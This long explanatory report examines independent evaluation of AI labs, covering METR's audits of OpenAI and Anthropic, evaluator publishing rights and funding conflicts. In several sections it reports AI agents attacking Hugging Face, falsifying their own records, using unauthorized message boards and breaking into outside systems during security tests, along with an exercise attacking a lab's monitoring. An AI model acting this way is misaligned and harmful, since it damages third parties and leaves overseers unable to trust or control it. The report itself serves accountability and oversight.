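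Labs run software that monitors their own AI agents for misbehavior. METR reported in March 2026 on a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems to find weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had suggested the collaboration.

OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11, 2026, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified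 this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22, more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. A company has good reason to keep the details of a security flaw private, at least until it has fixed the flaw, but that reason doesn't justify hiding that it made redactions. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

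### The Hugging Face investigation

During that exercise, OpenAI agreed to a separate investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR had published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, and it settled the terms with OpenAI the next day. The Redwood researcher on the team worked under contract to METR.

OpenAI defined the period in scope as June 26 to July 13. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software server that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. METR had independent support for the end date but no mandate to check the start date. The window excluded events that OpenAI had itself described in a public talk. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13.

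The team agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in internal use or never meant for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did the agents actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate instances of the models collaborate, and how?
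7. Did the test that the agents were taking contribute to their behavior?

The first six questions closely match ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. A company might like the seventh because the answer could shift some of the blame to the test, but it was a fair question. Perhaps 30–40% of the test's tasks had no legitimate solution, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. METR had also proposed asking whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, but neither question was included. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope.

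About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from changing a detail of the situation and rerunning the model to see whether it behaved differently.

#### Two further invitations

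OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from the evening of July 29 to July 31. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the agents' main message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

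OpenAI then invited them back for August 5 and 6. Before that visit, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for data that would let METR confirm it had seen all the relevant activity. METR said it was willing to proceed without the data if it could describe the gap. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantially more time to reconstruct the complete data.

During the second visit, the team tested how much agent activity was missing from the transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack. It then searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each of those 15 and found the agent for three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some matches the search missed, OpenAI estimated that METR's transcripts covered roughly 30% of agent activity.

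OpenAI shared this result and invited the team back again for August 15 and 16, with about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search like the one METR had proposed. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They learned only on this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, which is one of the report's main findings.

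OpenAI deserves credit for both invitations. It could have published after the first draft, but instead it helped show that its first selection of transcripts was inadequate. However, METR got the fuller data because OpenAI decided to provide it, and the investigators could not have collected it themselves.

#### What OpenAI could change in the report

At the start, METR and Redwood secured the right to describe the broad scope and terms of their engagement with OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so a reader judging what an agent intended often has to trust METR's paraphrase.

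OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR then made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Emphasis strongly affects what readers take from a 91-page report, and outsiders can't tell which passages changed or how. OpenAI drew on METR's findings in its own report on the incident, which METR did not see before both reports came out on the same day.

METR said in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. During the investigation, it was aware that its report might make other developers less willing to invite outsiders in. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". METR said it still stood by its substantive claims and conclusions, and that OpenAI had been very forthcoming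 with answers and data.

There is good reason to accept METR's defence of what it published. METR reported that roughly 700 agents joined the attack and that agents knew it was out of scope. It also discussed at length what the investigators could not establish, including whether the OpenAI model they used for analysis had misled them. These findings were awkward for OpenAI. But METR's defence of its published claims does not settle what it left out or played down, which is where its judgment calls would have had their effect.

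Its concern about deterring other labs is reasonable while investigations are voluntary, because a lab that expects harsh treatment can decline, and then nobody outside learns anything. The argument would be much weaker if a law required companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. When a company merely agrees to an outside evaluation, limits on reporting can remain even if no money changes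 hands, they write, and the Hugging Face investigation fits that description.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. At the same time, it announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

On paper, these terms are more generous than OpenAI's. The initial period is eight weeks, which the parties can extend by mutual agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it.

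Preparing for an outside investigation by METR seems to have made Anthropic's own search more thorough, even before METR reported. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found some that its earlier search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

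METR's list of publications runs to November 5 and includes no report on the incidents. Until METR publishes one, the agreement is evidence of what Anthropic promised METR could see, but little evidence of what METR will be able to publish.

### The terms side by side

| Engagement | Time and scope | Limits on the evidence | Company's say over publication | Payment to METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
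| GPT-4 and Claude pilots, 2023 | Informal tests of early models | No final GPT-4, no fine-tuning | Complete, under non-disclosure agreements | None; compute credits |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic's written case and supporting evidence | METR saw what Anthropic supplied | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR commented on the redactions | None |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Four companies, February 16 to March 16 | No fixed standard for what companies had to disclose | No approval of the public report; companies could redact, or leave silently | None |
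| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Three weeks, one METR researcher and one from Redwood | Escorts and OpenAI devices; fixes not verified | Broad summary only; METR could not independently disclose redactions | None, under METR's policy |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Six days in three visits, seven questions | OpenAI set the dates; no access to run the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; thirty raw reasoning excerpts | None; about $400,000 in free credits |
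| Anthropic's incidents, from September 2026 | Eight weeks, extendable | Wide access to transcripts and staff promised | No report by November 5 | None, under METR's policy |

Evaluators' access has improved a great deal since 2023, when METR could not test the model that OpenAI released. Their publishing rights have improved less steadily. METR had the most freedom over what it published in the four-company report, but five months later it published a summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. In the work inside OpenAI, closer access to people and systems came with tighter control over the text, which is unsurprising because evaluators who see more secrets could leak more of them.

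### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting such evaluators and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same for his company, and within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

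Anthropic soon named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab it assesses. The letter, signed by more than 200 researchers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

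At the end of September the heads of the leading labs signed an accord at the White House that included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The one-page text did not specify how the evaluations should work, so the companies and their evaluators had to settle that between themselves.

### The dispute over publishing

By October those talks had run into trouble. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The sources declined to be named because the matter was private, so their account remains an allegation. Reuters also saw a contract already in use that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the company's consent.

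Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides establish a working relationship. Anthropic thus confirmed that it wants approval rights over some evaluators, a few weeks after its chief executive had said that evaluators should publish without editorial control. The rule would apply to newcomers, which have less reputation to protect them, but not to an established group like METR.

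OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The monitoring exercise that ended in August did not follow that practice, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Labs say they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and the worry has some basis. METR worked with four competing companies in the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report*. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. One measure under discussion would have lab employees watch embedded teams as they work, which might make lab staff less candid with the evaluators. Another would bar evaluators embedded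 at one lab from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to individual researchers, an organization could still work with several labs by assigning different people to each. If it applied to whole organizations, a small nonprofit would have to choose one company and would depend on that company more than before.

### Employee-level access, and less

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the arrangement but had reservations about the size of the team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank examination, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with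 the documents and to leave a lot unreviewed.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups:

- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still awaits agreement on its scope.
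- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. It will publish two reports.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
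- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Under the publishing terms Apollo disclosed, OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring exercise. The terms are stricter for conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to attest. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay, but it also lets the company withhold the content of an employee's warning from the public if there is no written record of it.

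OpenAI described these arrangements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements and thought the four groups were well chosen, but argued that the agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI had anticipated such concerns, saying that it developed its procedures with input from the assessors to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that the industry had yet to standardize its norms.

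Some of the sharpest objections came from three former OpenAI safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had worked closely on the METR report about Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and he took no position on whether that was justified. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised the auditors employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

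The embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who may now be more careful about what they say to outsiders if thezvi's account of the dismissals is right. He also noted that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

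## What do the labs pay outside groups for?

Many safety groups, unlike METR, take money from the labs. It may pay for a study, a set of test questions, a security exercise or part of the group's running costs. The form of payment affects what the lab can expect in return and what it can later withhold.

### How each kind of payment can bias

An unrestricted gift supports the group as a whole, and the donor has no claim on any particular result. The pressure to please the donor comes when the gift is up for renewal, and it affects everything the group does. A project grant pays for one piece of research. Grantees can usually reach whatever conclusion the evidence supports, so bias is more likely to come earlier, when the funder chooses which questions to fund.

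A client that pays a fee for a service specifies what it is buying. It often owns the product, sees it first and can hire someone else next time. When payment depends on the outcome, the recipient has a financial reason to prefer one result. Anthropic's bug bounty pays people for finding jailbreaks, so they gain by reporting problems, whereas evaluators paid only if a model passed its tests would gain by passing it. Financial auditors are not allowed to accept fees that depend on their findings. An ordinary fee has nearly the same effect as one of these if the client rehires only evaluators whose findings it likes.

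### Grants for safety research

The labs jointly fund outside groups mainly through the AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with a little over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors. These four companies founded the Forum, the industry's safety association. Several philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also contributed. At Millrace's $275,000 per post, $10 million pays for about 36 years of one person's work.

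The nonprofit Meridian Institute at first administered the AI Safety Fund independently of the companies. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The companies' association now runs a fund meant to support independent research. In December 2025 it announced grantees selected from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. The Forum may have narrowed the focus only because little money is left, but the change gives it more influence over which questions are studied.

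The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio built to help determine whether a model could help someone do dangerous virology. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* calls this a critical question for developers and regulators. A lab that paid for such a test would get information it needs for its own release decisions, and the public would benefit too.

Labs also make their own grants. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in "Superalignment Fast Grants", in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for outside research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded its internal Superalignment team the following May. In July 2024 Anthropic invited outside groups to apply for money to build evaluations in areas it had listed. Both companies have also funded individual researchers through fellowships.

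More recently, the labs have put money into a fund they do not run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with Anthropic among its backers, and OpenAI pledged about $7.5 million to it in 2026. AISI selects the proposals, so a company can't reject one because the topic is awkward, though it can decline to contribute again.

### Gifts to the Youth AI Safety Institute

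The Youth AI Safety Institute opened in 2026 as part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises American families on media and technology. A CNN report carried by KRDO put the institute's starting budget at $20 million a year, roughly twice the AI Safety Fund's total starting amount. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI) and Pinterest as industry-related funders, alongside philanthropies such as the Walton Family Foundation, but gives no amounts.

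The Institute plans to set safety standards for AI products that children use and test products against them. The objection is that two of its funders are tied to companies whose chatbots it would have to test. Such companies would benefit from a standard that their products already meet and their competitors' do not. Common Sense Media replies that the Institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and that funders have no say.

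The record so far gives some support to that reply. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", the same rating it gave the Gemini product for schools from Google, which is not on the list of funders. It rated Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, an "unacceptable risk" and Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk". Claude did best of the four, but this may reflect real differences between the products, and four ratings are too few to show favoritism. A harsh rating of a funder's product from the new Institute would be better evidence of independence.

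The gift is only part of the relationship with OpenAI. The two organizations began working together on AI guidelines and educational materials in 2024, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). In January 2026, before the Institute opened, they announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children and AI that merged two competing proposals, as Common Sense Media (2026) reported. Common Sense Media wrote the measure, which would require companies to check users' ages and would ban advertising targeted at children. Campaign allies need each other's goodwill in a way that a donor and a recipient may not, and a rule that funders have no say in research doesn't address this dependence.

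Other institutions may rely on the Institute's independence too. Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (2026) describes a Harvard program on young people and AI that will run in collaboration with the Institute.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, which measures how well AI models do advanced mathematics. Working mathematicians wrote the problems, many without knowing that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training.

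According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

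Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the contract without an amount. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is right and OpenAI paid all of it, the contract was worth between a tenth and a half of the $4.1 million that Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, gave it in April 2024. Epoch could probably have survived without this money, but it wasn't a trivial amount.

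#### The late disclosure

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On December 20 OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had solved about 25%. The same day Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned.

In January 2025 a contractor complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that contributors had not been told about the funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians had worked on the problems. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use them.

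Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later added that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the November announcement, but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch.

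The two accounts are compatible if Epoch could say it had a sponsor but not name it. In that case, OpenAI is responsible for the secrecy about its name in the weeks when the benchmark was building its reputation, while Epoch is responsible for accepting the clause and for not telling every contributor what it could. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch had told some contributors about lab funding but not others.

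#### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. Epoch planned to test models on 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from all developers. This set was unfinished in January 2025, when Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch could not yet vouch for the 25% score. He personally thought the score was legitimate.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong wanted the agreement in writing, and some pointed out that it would not address their main worry, which was that a lab that can run a test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between versions of a model without training on the test. Rival labs would get only the scores that Epoch produced for them.

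The economist Paul Romer attacked the holdout plan in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that OpenAI would still receive the text of all the problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently.

Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI said it had tuned the model for speed. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's December figure of 25% was false, because the tests may have covered different versions of o3 under different conditions. But Epoch did publish a result that embarrassed OpenAI, its sponsor.

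Romer's point about the problem texts still applies to part of the benchmark. In 2026 Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* set out exactly what OpenAI could see. Of the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers, it had the text of all of them and the solutions to 237. Of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 with their solutions and had not seen the other 20 at all. Epoch compared the models' scores on the two groups:

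| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Both models did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had, the opposite of what one would expect if it had trained them on the solutions, though the held-out problems may have been easier. Epoch found neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro statistically significant. Tiers 1–3 had only 53 held-out problems, so the ten-point gap there has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. It is consistent with no advantage for OpenAI or with a sizeable one, and it doesn't show what happened with o3.

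#### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry money and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI remains a customer and paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. That June, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems.

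Ownership also changed with Epoch AI's newer benchmark, a set of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch developed it independently and owns it outright, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check answers, so no lab has an exclusive right to them. OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026.

Epoch has also done paid work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a project. A rule against contracts that hide the client's name would have prevented the FrontierMath problem more directly than either practice.

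### Evaluators that live on contracts

Epoch gets most of its money from donors. A commercial evaluator has to earn its income from clients, and there are few frontier labs to sell to. Apollo Research is now a for-profit company with venture investors, who expect it to keep winning contracts. It has more to lose than a donor-funded group if a lab switches to another evaluator. Its publishing terms with OpenAI protect the text of a report, but OpenAI could still decline to hire it again.

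Irregular, a Tel Aviv security-testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, builds simulated networks in which labs test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. It raised $80 million from investors in 2025, but little is public about what the labs pay it. Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached the internet during tests with Irregular in 2026 and broke into outside organizations' systems. These break-ins were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment.

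#### Who was responsible?

The most detailed account comes from Anthropic, one of the clients. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company, extracting credentials and reaching a database of several hundred rows. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

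Irregular operated the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic wrote the instructions, which set no limits on where the models could look, and ran the models without the monitoring and misuse filters it uses in its products. The incidents Anthropic first disclosed dated back to April, but it began its review only on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said that either company could have checked the internet connections beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly.

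Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though it did not claim to be solely at fault, and it promised stricter checks on its contractors. This is sensible for the client, which knows more about what its unreleased model can do and can stop the test at any time. But it does not excuse a contractor whose job is to build a sealed environment.

Security experts criticized Irregular's own findings, The Record reported in *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. The company did not say how many incidents there had been. It argued that the cases already public came from one test scenario and were "not materially separate", then referred to many incidents at several organizations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that the two statements could not both be true and that an outside reader could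 not check any of the claims. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec found it confusing that Irregular presented test monitoring as a hard problem, since that is essentially the company's job.

Irregular also said it had no evidence that a customer's systems had been breached. Its customers are the labs, so this statement did not cover the organizations that Claude broke into. Irregular did not say whether it had notified everyone affected, although Anthropic had contacted two of the three organizations in its own cases and was still trying to reach the third. A contractor has a reason to reassure the companies that pay it, but the outsiders who were harmed had no contract with anyone involved.

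AISI gave a fuller account of problems in its own tests that summer. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026). These failures were of a different kind because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI named the models, said when the actions were detected and committed to an independent review. It also needs the labs' cooperation, but they don't pay it fees.

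Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when the reporter Alexander Martin asked whether any of the affected organizations were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted the companies.

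## Does philanthropy built on lab shares compromise the groups it funds?

A safety group that refuses all contracts and gifts from a lab can still depend on money that grows with the lab's share price. Some founders, employees and early investors practice lab-equity philanthropy, meaning they give their shares in frontier labs, or the proceeds, to charity. The donor may never have worked for the lab, and the money may pass through two or three organizations before it reaches a researcher.

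The money available for philanthropy from lab shares grew enormously in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Most of it will go to causes unrelated to AI, but even a small fraction could exceed everything AI safety research has received so far.

### Who holds the shares

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit. A spokesperson said they wanted to avoid profiting personally, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in 2025 and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A 0.8% stake would be worth $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 fundraising, and $12 billion at the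 November price.

The couple give mainly through a foundation called Good Ventures, which has no staff. Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded and Tuna chairs, does the research and recommends grants. Tuna told Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the couple had always meant the organization to serve other donors too, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million from those donors. Coefficient is legally separate from Good Ventures, but most of the money it has directed has come from the couple's fortune.

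Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in May 2021. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the money behind AI safety groups. The fund is older than the investment, so his giving did not begin with Anthropic's success. It is unclear how much of his giving now comes from his Anthropic shares.

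Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price of the stock market debut. In early 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge does not specify recipients. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder will soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children.

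Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. About half take part in a program that matches their equity donations with company shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so nonprofits hoping for this money must wait.

The company itself has committed 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the November price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It may add another 2% each time its valuation rises 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic has said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company, so a grant from it would come from a lab, unlike a grant from a founder's private foundation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that whether the fund serves the public good "remains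 to be seen".

The OpenAI Foundation holds most of the charitable money on OpenAI's side. In a July 2026 conversation published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimated that the Foundation and Anthropic's donors would together have about $400 billion, roughly half of it the Foundation's. The Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That would be about 0.5% of $200 billion. Berger suspects that the Foundation will eventually become a private foundation, which American law generally requires to pay out 5% of its assets a year. At that rate it would pay out about $10 billion a year.

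| Holder | Size | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit | Up to 0.8% of Anthropic, or $12 billion | The couple, probably on Coefficient Giving's advice |
| Jaan Tallinn | Unclear | Tallinn, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion pledged | Each founder |
| Anthropic's employees | Unclear; matching shares from the company | Each employee |
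| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | Perhaps $200 billion | The Foundation, which also oversees OpenAI |

The amount that reaches safety groups depends on how fast the donors give. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe assumed that donors would give away 10% of about $370 billion in assets each year, or $37 billion. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out in the Asterisk conversation that wealthy people have usually given away 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, the total would be under $6 billion a year. If safety groups got 1% of the money, they would receive $370 million a year at Ransohoff's rate and about $56 million at the 1.5% rate.

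For comparison, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40% of the funding it could trace. These figures are rough. The essay elsewhere gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes, but the Associated Press puts that total above $8 billion.

### Kevin Bass's argument

Two days after Dario Amodei's call for embedded evaluators in September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), replied that METR could not do this work independently. His argument runs as follows:

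1. Moskovitz put Anthropic stock now worth more than $7 billion into Good Ventures, where it makes up most of the portfolio.
2. Good Ventures is the overwhelming funder of a network of safety groups that includes METR.
3. If Anthropic collapsed, many of METR's funders would go under too. If Anthropic does well, they will have more to give.
4. METR therefore can't afford to harm Anthropic, and nobody should trust its assessments of the company.

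Bass concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The same funders support the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters' work in major publications. Bass described a feedback loop in which alarming coverage makes Anthropic's models look powerful and encourages regulation that suits the company. He argued that this raises the value of the company's stock, which pays for more alarming coverage.

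The post had drawn nearly five million views when Protos covered it. Protos said it had not evaluated whether the claims were true.

### Which links hold?

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna gave an Anthropic stake to a nonprofit | Documented | Moskovitz and a spokesperson both confirmed it |
| The stake is worth more than $7 billion | Inferred | Forbes gave 0.8% as an upper limit |
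| Good Ventures holds it | Inferred | Moskovitz said "our foundation"; the filing does not list Anthropic |
| It is most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unverified | Depends on the two claims above and on the date of the filing |
| Good Ventures is a major funder of METR | Unverified | METR's donor list includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Contradicted | METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their free tokens |
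| METR can't criticize Anthropic | Contradicted in part | METR has published unfavorable findings |

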